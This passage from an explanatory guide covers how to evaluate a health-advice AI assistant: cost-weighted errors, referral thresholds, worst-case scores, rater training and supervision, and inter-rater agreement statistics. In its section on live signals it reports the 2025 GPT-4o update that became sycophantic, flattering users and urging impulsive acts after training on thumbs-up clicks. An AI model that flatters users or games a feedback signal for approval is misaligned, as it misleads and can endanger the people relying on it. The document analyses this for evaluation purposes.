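Opitz makes a case for macro recall, the plain average of the recall for each category. The silent version gets 50%, the current one 85% and the cautious one 90%, and these figures would not change if emergencies became more common. But the make-up of the sample determines how much macro recall penalises a missed emergency relative to a needless referral. With 20 emergencies and 980 other messages, one missed emergency lowers the score as much as 49 needless referrals. With 100 emergencies and 900 other messages, it would lower the score as much as nine. Nobody has asked whether this weighting matches the harm each error causes.

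### Putting a cost on each mistake

The company can instead assign a cost to each kind of mistake and add up the cost of all the mistakes the system makes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that these costs can represent wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decision, so the company only has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is relative to the others.

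This matters most when failures differ in severity. Suppose that raters check 1,000 replies from each of two systems and record whether each unsafe reply could cause severe harm. System A has 20 failures, one of them severe. System B has 10 failures, four of them severe. If an ordinary failure costs 1 and a severe one costs 100, the totals are:

A: 19 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 119

B: 6 × 1 + 4 × 100 = 406

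System B fails half as often as system A, but its weighted failure total is more than three times as high when each severe failure counts as 100 ordinary ones. The exact weight hardly matters, because B is the better choice only if a severe failure is less than about 4.3 times as bad as an ordinary one. However, the difference between one and four severe failures could easily be chance, so the company would want a larger sample before acting on it.

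Translation researchers have tried to choose such weights from data. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues set the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems. They dropped the "critical" level that many such schemes include because they expected raters to disagree about where it began. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) likewise compared four sets of weights and kept the one with the most stable ranking. But the stability of a ranking has no bearing on how many confusing replies are as bad as one that recommends a lethal dose. A company that evaluates health advice also needs the critical level.

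Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, weighted errors by severity in a medical test. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take next. Specialists rated how far each action's benefit outweighed its harm, and how serious the harm would be if a doctor wrongly took the action or wrongly left it out. Wu and colleagues then gave more severe errors more weight when calculating precision and recall. Precision falls when a system recommends harmful actions, and recall falls when it leaves out necessary ones.

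Recall was worse than precision for nearly every system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Depending on the system, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Wu and colleagues also found that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Most evaluations lack such a comparison, and without one you can't tell from a failure rate whether people are better off with the system.

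### How sure to be before acting

The costs also determine how likely an emergency must be before the assistant should tell someone to go to hospital. Let p be the probability that a message describes an emergency. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, here a needless referral, and C_FN is the cost of a false negative, a missed emergency. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the assistant refers the user, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, and if it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Referral is therefore cheaper when:

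(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%. The assistant should refer someone with a 3% chance of a heart attack, even though that person is almost certainly fine. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

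Doctors can use the same formula in reverse. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Most people find it easier to say how many biopsies they would accept than how many times worse one error is than the other.

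The rule only works if the probabilities are right, meaning that about 2 in 100 of the messages given a 2% chance of being emergencies really are. In *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, Sheng and Ling compared the formula with a threshold chosen by trying many values on past data. The threshold chosen this way gave clearly lower costs on nine of 12 datasets, probably because the classifiers' probabilities were inaccurate. A company that relies on an AI model's stated confidence should expect the same problem and check its threshold against labelled messages.

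The formula also assumes that the burden of each referral stays the same, however many there are. Near the 2% threshold, about 49 of every 50 people the assistant refers don't need emergency care, and if they fill the waiting room, they delay everyone else's treatment. Flores and colleagues treat decisions under a fixed capacity as a separate kind. If a nurse line can take 40 calls a day, the assistant has to rank its users by urgency, and the useful metric is how many of the real emergencies are among the top 40.

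### Who sets the costs

The ratio of 50 in this example is invented, and the real one can't be derived statistically. Van Calster and colleagues want such ratios to be set on medical grounds and expect them to vary with the patient, the health system and the clinician. They discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between major and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries proposed risk thresholds from 5% to 40% for the major operation. A clinician who uses the 5% threshold accepts 19 needless major operations for every cancer treated, compared with 1.5 at 40%.

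For the health assistant, the company should not set the ratio alone, because it may fear one lawsuit over a missed heart attack more than a hundred wasted trips that other people pay for. Emergency physicians know how a delay harms a patient, and users know how an ambulance bill or a lost day's pay affects them.

These groups don't have to agree on a number. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test or model if it does best across the whole range of reasonable preferences. The table below applies this to the three versions of the assistant and to a policy of sending everyone to hospital. It shows the total harm per 1,000 messages, counting a needless referral as 1.

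| Policy | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 50 | Miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent version | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Current version | 95 | 295 | 1,045 |
| Cautious version | 160 | 200 | 350 |
| Refer everyone | 980 | 980 | 980 |

The cautious version is better than the current one if a missed emergency is worse than about 26 needless referrals. If everyone the company consults puts the ratio between 30 and 200, it can choose the cautious version without resolving their disagreement. If some of them put it at 10, the choice depends on whose view counts, and the company has to say so openly or build a version that misses few emergencies but raises fewer false alarms.

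The comparison should include the policies of referring nobody and referring everybody, because a good model sometimes barely improves on one of them. Van Calster and colleagues tested the tumour model on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At the 10% threshold, it flagged 414 of the cancers and 164 benign tumours. Counting each needless operation as a ninth of a cancer found, the model's net benefit is (414 − 164/9) / 894 = 0.44. The net benefit of major surgery for every woman is 0.43. The model separates cancers from benign tumours very well, but at this threshold it adds little to operating on everyone.

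### Worst cases and subgroups

All the metrics so far are totals or averages, which can hide a few terrible replies or one group of users who receive most of the bad ones.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so HealthBench includes a worst-of-k score alongside its average. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), which used the same kind of score on 60 cases with 10 answers each, describes the calculation. For each case, k of the answers are drawn at random and the lowest score is kept. These lowest scores are then averaged over all cases. If an assistant answers a question 10 times and scores 0.8 nine times and 0.1 once, its average is 0.73. A random draw of five answers includes the bad one half the time, so the expected worst-of-5 score is 0.45. The worst-of-10 score is 0.1 because it covers all 10 answers.

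*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case scores on HealthBench were about a third lower than average scores, even though leading models had doubled their averages within a year. Those models are now old, but worst-case scores still matter because if thousands of people ask about chest pain, some of them will get the assistant's worst answer.

Worst-of-k scores fall as k rises, so they can be compared only if k is the same. They are also very sensitive to labelling errors, since one reply that a rater wrongly marks as terrible can become the score for the whole case. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) adds two measures that depend less on a single result: the average of the worst fifth of runs, and the share of runs that reach a set standard. For the health assistant, the share is probably easier to explain to the people who approve releases.

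A subgroup metric is the chosen metric calculated separately for each kind of user or question. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 replies went to adults asking about themselves and 100 to parents of infants. If 72 replies in the first group and 28 in the second were unsafe, the overall rate is 10%, but the rate for parents is 28%. A new version could lower the overall rate while making the advice on infants worse. The company can prevent this by setting a limit for each group as well as for the whole. It should pick the groups beforehand, because among 50 small groups a few will look alarming by chance.

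### Live signals and the GPT-4o rollback

Labels from clinicians take days or weeks. Once the assistant is in use, the company gets faster signals from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and from whether they come back, which companies call retention. In an A/B test, the company gives a randomly chosen group of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. These signals cost little and come from real conversations, but they measure safety only indirectly. Retention can mislead, for example, because a parent whose baby recovered after good advice has no reason to return, and someone the assistant keeps frightening may return every day.

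In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time, based on such signals. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

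During training, OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy.

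The only warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to spend time talking with each new model before release. Some of them felt that this one was slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI relied on the metrics over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it couldn't measure them exactly and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, try some updates on volunteers first, and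 give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction.

The episode illustrates Goodhart's law, which usually states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Users may click thumbs-up because a reply helped them or because it flattered them. As long as nobody trains on the clicks, they can be a fair guide to helpfulness. Once developers reward a model for them, training favours whatever earns more clicks, and agreeing with people is often easier than giving them a better answer. The clicks can then go up while the replies get worse. OpenAI's A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because it relied partly on the same clicks.

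The hands-on testers had an advantage here because their impressions were not part of the metrics OpenAI was trying to improve. This doesn't show that such impressions are reliable in general, since OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Several changes also went into the update at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

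The health company can still use live signals, but mainly to detect problems. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a sudden rise in thumbs-downs after a release is a good reason to investigate and perhaps roll the release back. A rise in thumbs-ups is a much weaker reason to release, especially if the company has trained the assistant on thumbs-ups.

### Passing the tests and passing review

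Automatic tests can also be a poor stand-in for the decision people want to make. The best evidence comes from programming, where tests are unusually precise. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an AI model writes a patch (a change to the project's code), which passes if the changed code passes the project's tests. But a project's maintainers don't accept every patch that passes.

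METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured the difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted. Nearly all the AI patches had passed the automated tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

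The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had once accepted all of them. METR treated this as the best score a model could reasonably get and divided the models' rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The maintainers' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below the test pass rates before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

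Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's style. Others broke other parts of the code or failed to solve the problem, and a team deciding whether to use AI patches would want to give those failures much more weight. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so that figure may partly reflect that person's standards.

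METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after criticism. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and its article *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* also describes tests with the opposite fault of rejecting valid solutions.

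The health company could copy METR's design. It would take its assistant's replies that had passed the automatic checks, mix in replies written by experienced physicians, and ask clinicians which ones they would send to a patient. The share of physicians' replies that the clinicians rejected would show how much of the assistant's rejection rate comes from strict reviewers.

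## Recruiting, training and supervising raters

METR needed only four reviewers for its study, but the health company needs labels for 1,000 replies now and for a new sample with each new version of its assistant. It has to find people who can judge the replies, teach them the guideline and keep checking their work.

### Who does the work

Crowd workers do short tasks through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They are suited to questions that any careful reader can answer, such as whether a reply is confusing or rude. For *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), researchers paid 35 Prolific workers $16 an hour to check ratings of the evidence in legal cases.

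The hourly rate can understate the cost, because companies also pay for labels they can't use. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how well people and AI models can tell whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 workers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowd workers who had described themselves as experts in English. With so few students, the difference could be chance.

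Large AI companies mostly use contractors, hired through intermediaries. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the Dutch research group SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 firms that supply this labour to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some are outsourcing firms, such as Appen and TELUS Digital. Others, such as Mercor and Scale AI, run platforms with large pools of freelancers. Contractors suit long projects because the same people can stay long enough to learn complicated guidelines.

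*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers in mid-2025 and found a median wage of $15 an hour. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes journalists who worked for Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns. One earned $17 to $20 an hour on most projects and another about $35. The first rated real, anonymised chats, some of them about health, against a rubric and looked up any scientific facts. A rater working this way may catch a wrong dose but is less likely to notice that the assistant should have asked about pregnancy.

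A physician is more likely to notice, but costs far more. If three raters spend five minutes on each of 1,000 replies, the work takes 250 hours, which costs $4,000 at $16 an hour or $37,500 if physicians charge, say, $150. To save money, the company could have contractors read everything and send physicians only the replies they flag. The rater in the earlier two-by-two table flagged 125 replies. Physicians reviewing those would correct the 45 false alarms but never see the 20 unsafe replies among the 875 that the rater passed. The company therefore has to send physicians a random sample of the passed replies too. Even a sample of 200 would contain only four or five unsafe ones.

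### Checking the work step by step

Published studies seldom describe how researchers prepared their raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from computational-linguistics papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers mentioned training for only 18.7% of the tasks, and those that evaluated models gave less detail than those that built datasets. Some teams probably trained their raters without mentioning it.

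The health company could start with a qualification test. Candidates read the guideline and judge ten replies that the physician panel has already judged, half of them unsafe. With a pass mark of eight, about 5% of people who click at random would pass. The test would also fail 7% of candidates who are right nine times out of ten, and 32% of those who are right eight times out of ten. A longer test would reduce these errors, but no entry test can show whether someone will still be reading carefully a month later.

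Raters next work through practice items, judging each reply before seeing the panel's verdict and the reason for it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend one or more practice rounds in which a researcher can answer questions. They also advise keeping the tasks short, since tired raters make more errors. Practice catches misreadings of the guideline, such as marking overcautious replies unsafe. It can't fix a bad guideline, and it may hide one by teaching everybody the same mistake. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who pursued agreement about violence on television so intently that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

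Raters then label blind and independently, without knowing which version of the assistant wrote a reply or seeing anyone else's label. Labelling independently keeps one rater's opinion from influencing the others, but it doesn't prevent them all from making the same mistake. Raters should not see an AI model's suggestions either. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, showing some of them labels suggested by an AI model. Those who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident. They adopted so many of the suggestions that the mix of labels changed significantly, and AI models scored higher when measured against these labels.

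The company hides items with known answers among the ordinary ones to catch raters who stop paying attention. About half of the hidden items should be unsafe, so that nobody can do well by marking everything acceptable. Hidden items usually have obvious answers, because a company can't fairly penalise someone over a debatable one. They therefore reveal little about how raters handle hard cases. Schroeder and colleagues used questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks, and the AI suggestions did not significantly change that rate, even though they changed the labels on the other items.

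Double labelling means giving a share of the replies to a second rater. If the two raters disagree on 20 of 200 replies, the company should expect that a second rater would also have disagreed on about 80 of the 800 replies that only one person labelled. Double labelling exposes slips and unclear instructions, but not errors that both raters make.

Adjudication then settles the disputed labels. To check their AI model's work, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had at least two people read each paper in a small set and record up to 26 details about each labelling task in it. The readers gave the same answer 79.2% of the time. They discussed their differences, and a third person settled any that remained. The work cost about €6,300 in staff time for 72 tasks, or €88 per task. The team dropped a third of the original 61 papers because readers could not agree on how many tasks a paper contained or found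 its structure too complicated. The health company can't drop its disputed replies, because they may well include the most dangerous ones. Discussion can also produce wrong labels, because a junior rater may give way to a senior one who is wrong.

Finally, raters' standards can drift over months. To detect this, the company mixes the same 100 anchor replies, unmarked, into the raters' work every few months. Suppose raters call 50 of them unsafe in January and 58 in June. The replies haven't changed, so the raters have become stricter, which may explain part of any rise in the assistant's unsafe rate over that period. The anchors can't show which standard was right, and they stop working if raters recognise them. They also become outdated as the assistant starts making new kinds of mistakes.

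### Large operations at OpenAI and Google

Most large rating operations exist mainly to improve models, but they show how companies manage large numbers of raters. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and rate and criticise the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information first but that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

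*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published a week later, on 22 September, draws on further internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. One document mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors. Some contractors review others' work, partly to catch people using AI. The instructions forbid reviewers to use AI, even for translation or grammar, and also forbid AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Reviewers instead look for a pattern of clues, such as repetitive wording or very fast work, and must not tell the other contractors which clues led to their detection.

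Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said both the AI use and the dismissals were constant, and another shared what appeared to be their own termination letter. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, said they either chose between outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. Random choices could have some effect on the health company's evaluation, because a rater who clicks at random marks half of all replies unsafe. If such raters supplied 5% of the labels and everyone else correctly marked 10% of replies unsafe, the company would report that 12% were unsafe.

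GlobalLogic, an American subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, does much of Google's rating. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters on a Google contract in May 2025. General raters started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", most of whom had a master's degree or doctorate, started at $20 for the same kind of work. The company laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025 and dismissed three others during a union campaign. Content moderators had to be 97% accurate, but a new rule stopped them from asking each other many questions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions.

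Accounts of time limits come from the workers themselves. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a fact-checker who worked for Google through GlobalLogic described having five minutes per task under close monitoring. A worker at Telus, another supplier, said the company allowed five minutes to check a YouTube video for rule-breaking, even if the video lasted three hours, and didn't pay for any extra time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that raters used to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater could then approve clearly written health advice without anyone checking that the dose it gave was correct.

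### How working conditions can affect labels

A time limit is likely to make raters miss unsafe replies. A rater with two minutes for a long reply may skim the end, where a dangerous dose could be, and mark the reply acceptable. The assistant then looks safer than it is. Raters may also skip long items. In the union survey, 69% of workers had target times, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for lack of time. If raters skip mostly long and complicated replies, the labelled replies no longer represent the sample the company drew.

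Paying by the task, or only for an allotted time, adds to the pressure. Outlier workers interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* got a reduced rate once a task ran over its time, and on some projects got nothing if they still didn't finish. One American teacher with a doctorate spent two hours revising a document, but could find and fix only one of the two faults the system had flagged, and faced getting no pay. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions. Outlier's owner, Scale AI, told SOMO that workers on another of its platforms, Remotasks, choose their own hours and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage.

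Raters who fear dismissal have a reason to guess what a reviewer will think. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench judgements, so nobody could honestly match a reviewer 97% of the time on items that difficult. A rater who needs the job may therefore learn the reviewers' habits and avoid the "cannot tell" button. The company would see agreement rise and might mistake it for better work. Not telling raters about their mistakes doesn't help either. In the survey, only 14% of workers found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and some never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work.

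These effects are plausible, but the survey and press interviews recorded how workers remembered their working conditions, not how accurate their labels were. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited participants through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. The health company could measure the effect of time limits directly by giving the same 200 replies to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one with three minutes per reply and one with no time limit, and comparing both groups' ratings with the physician panel's.

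### Raters who use AI

A rater who asks a chatbot for the answer can defeat the purpose of human labels. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) warns that this matters most for judgements that depend on human taste or expertise, such as which of two replies people prefer. Chatbot answers would also spoil a test of an AI judge, because the test would partly compare one AI model with another.

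The best-measured rate of outside help comes from online surveys. Researchers recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025 for *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*. They flagged people who pasted text or typed far too few characters for the length of their answer, then checked each case by hand. About 9% had submitted answers consistent with help from AI or another outside source, despite measures to deter this.

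Other figures vary widely because they measure different things:

| Source | What people did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Submitted text they had probably not typed themselves | About 9% |
| *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) | Copied or pasted on a page with an open question, in a Prolific pilot without bot protection | 45% |
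| Stanford Graduate School of Business | Told researchers they had used AI in at least some of their survey work, among about 800 Prolific users | Nearly a third |
| Bradley, Prolific's chief executive | Triggered checks for AI agents that complete surveys on their own, on platforms other than Mechanical Turk | 1% or less |

People can copy and paste for innocent reasons, so 45% probably overestimates AI use. Bradley's figure comes from a company with a stake in the result, and it leaves out people who paste in a chatbot's text themselves. None of the four applies directly to the health company, whose raters mostly click "unsafe" or "acceptable". A rater can read a chatbot's verdict on a phone and click the matching button without leaving unusual keystrokes.

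The company's hidden items won't catch these raters either. In the keystroke research, the people who had cheated outperformed the others, in some cases by a wide margin. Bradley reports that AI agents scored at least as well as the average person on nearly every measure of quality. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* proposes a different check, which scores people's labels on the information they add to an AI model's answers, so a rater who only copies a chatbot adds nothing. The check needs items on which people and AI models differ, because on obvious ones an honest rater's labels look the same as copied ones.

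Prolific sells a check based on behaviour, such as pasting and switching between browser tabs, unlike the text detectors that OpenAI's contractors may not use. Prolific's figures show that the check wrongly flags 0.6% of honest participants. If 90 of 1,000 raters use AI, it would wrongly flag five or six people, few compared with the number it might catch. If only ten use AI, it would wrongly flag about six and correctly flag at most ten. Before dismissing anyone, the health company should have the person label a few new replies on a video call and explain each verdict.

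## Measuring how far raters agree

A video call can show whether one rater understands the guideline. To find out whether its raters apply the guideline the same way, the company compares the labels that different raters gave the same replies. This comparison measures reliability, and agreement on the same set of labels can look mediocre or excellent depending on the statistic used.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

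Suppose two raters, A and B, each label the same 1,000 replies:

| | B: "unsafe" | B: "acceptable" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "unsafe" | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A: "acceptable" | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of replies to which both raters gave the same label, here (20 + 940) / 1,000, or 96%. Two people who never read the replies could come close to that figure. If each marked 40 replies unsafe at random, they would still agree on about 92% of the sample, because both would label nearly every reply "acceptable".

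In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. "Chance" has a narrow meaning in this formula. It supposes that each rater keeps marking the same share of replies unsafe, but chooses them without regard to their content or to the other rater's choices. Both raters would then say "unsafe" for 0.04 × 0.04 of the replies and "acceptable" for 0.96 × 0.96:

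p_e = 0.0016 + 0.9216 = 0.9232

κ = (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. These raters' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.

The company can also measure agreement on the unsafe replies alone. The two raters gave 80 "unsafe" labels between them, and 40 of those went to replies that both had marked unsafe. Agreement on the unsafe class is therefore 50%, which means that when one rater calls a reply unsafe, the other calls it acceptable half the time. The calculation is the same as for F1, with one rater's labels treated as the answer key.

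### Why kappa depends on prevalence

Now suppose the same raters label 1,000 hand-picked replies, about half of them unsafe. They agree that 480 are unsafe and 480 are acceptable, and again disagree on 40, with each rater marking 20 of those unsafe. Agreement is still 96%, but chance agreement is now only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.92.

Both sets have 40 disputed replies, but kappa is lower in the ordinary sample because the two raters both called only 20 replies unsafe there, compared with 480 in the hand-picked set. When two raters mark the same share of replies unsafe, kappa equals their agreement on the unsafe class, corrected for the agreement that random marking would produce. That gives (50% − 4%) / (100% − 4%), or 0.48, for the ordinary sample and (96% − 50%) / (100% − 50%), or 0.92, for the hand-picked set.

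Equally careful raters can therefore get very different kappas, depending on how common the label is. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, simulated raters who each got 10% of their judgements wrong at random. A version of kappa for several raters averaged 0.63 when half the items truly had the label, and 0.52 when a fifth did. If only 4% did, the same error rate would give about 0.21. The company's kappa could fall after a new version of the assistant halved the number of unsafe replies, even if its raters were as accurate as before.

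Kappa is of little use when a rater gives every item the same label. If one rater marks every reply acceptable and the other does not, kappa is exactly 0, however many labels match. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used AI models to find reports of AI harms on social media. Two annotators checked samples of the models' work, and kappa was 0.000 for some samples because one annotator had chosen the dominant answer every time. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for a question on which two raters had agreed about all 14 models. But when both raters give every item the same score, the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined. The raters agree perfectly in such a sample, but it doesn't show whether they would recognise an exception.

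### The dispute over Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed a coefficient called AC1 to stay high in such cases. It uses the same formula as kappa with a different chance term. For two categories, with π as the average share of replies that the raters mark unsafe, the term is:

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

In the ordinary sample, chance agreement is 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768, so AC1 is (0.96 − 0.0768) / (1 − 0.0768), or about 0.96. In the hand-picked set, AC1 is 0.92, the same as kappa.

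Gwet defends this choice in AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* by arguing that raters recognise easy cases and guess only on hard ones, so they can agree by luck on only a small part of the sample. Kappa's chance term overcorrects because it treats every label as unrelated to the item. AC1 instead uses an estimate of how often raters guess, and assumes that their guesses match half the time when there are two categories. Guessing can't be observed, so the estimate comes from the balance of the labels, assuming that very lopsided labels mean few guesses. In the ordinary sample, the estimate is about 15%. But a rater who marks nearly everything acceptable out of habit also produces lopsided labels.

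Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2π(1 − π) is also the probability that two raters disagree when their labels are unrelated. As labels become more lopsided, this probability falls and AC1 rises, so such raters can score close to 1. The table below compares the two pairs of labels above with two invented failures, in which each rater also marks 40 of 1,000 replies unsafe.

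| | Ordinary sample | Hand-picked set | Raters mark 40 each at random | Raters never mark the same reply unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement on the unsafe class | 50% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0 | −0.04 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

AC1 gives the two raters who never agree about an unsafe reply almost the same score as the careful raters of the hand-picked set.

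However, the best experimental evidence favours AC1 over kappa. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could estimate how much agreement came from luck. They built 384 rating sessions from the results and compared seven statistics with the true reliability of each session. Percent agreement predicted true reliability best, explaining 84% of the variation between sessions. AC1 explained 72% and kappa only 31%. In the sessions where 99% of the items belonged in one category, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and kappa 0.04.

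But that true figure gives every item the same weight. Suppose raters are wrong about a fifth of all replies and only 1% of replies are unsafe. About 96% of their "unsafe" labels would then be wrong, and a kappa near zero would correctly indicate that those labels are unreliable. This resembles an older reply to Gwet. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Kraemer and colleagues argued in 2002 that any measurement is hard to make reliable when the things measured are nearly all alike.

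Çetin and Danış (2026), in *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, had three emergency physicians review the same 117 hospital records to find patients who had received a urinary catheter without a valid reason. Using the same checklist, the physicians would have reported rates of 0.9%, 8.5% and 25.6%. Only one patient was flagged by all three, while 30 were flagged by at least one. AC1 was 0.79, but kappa was 0.20. A hospital that looked only at AC1 might have concluded that it didn't matter who carried out the audit. The physicians had no practice session together, so training might have narrowed the gap.

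For the health company, agreement on the unsafe class is the most useful of these figures, because unsafe replies are the reason for the evaluation. Kappa summarizes this agreement reasonably well when unsafe replies are rare. AC1 better reflects how many replies get the same label, but it will be high for almost any two raters who flag few replies. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main statistic in advance and report at least one other, so that nobody can pick the most flattering figure afterwards.

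### More raters, missing labels and numerical scores

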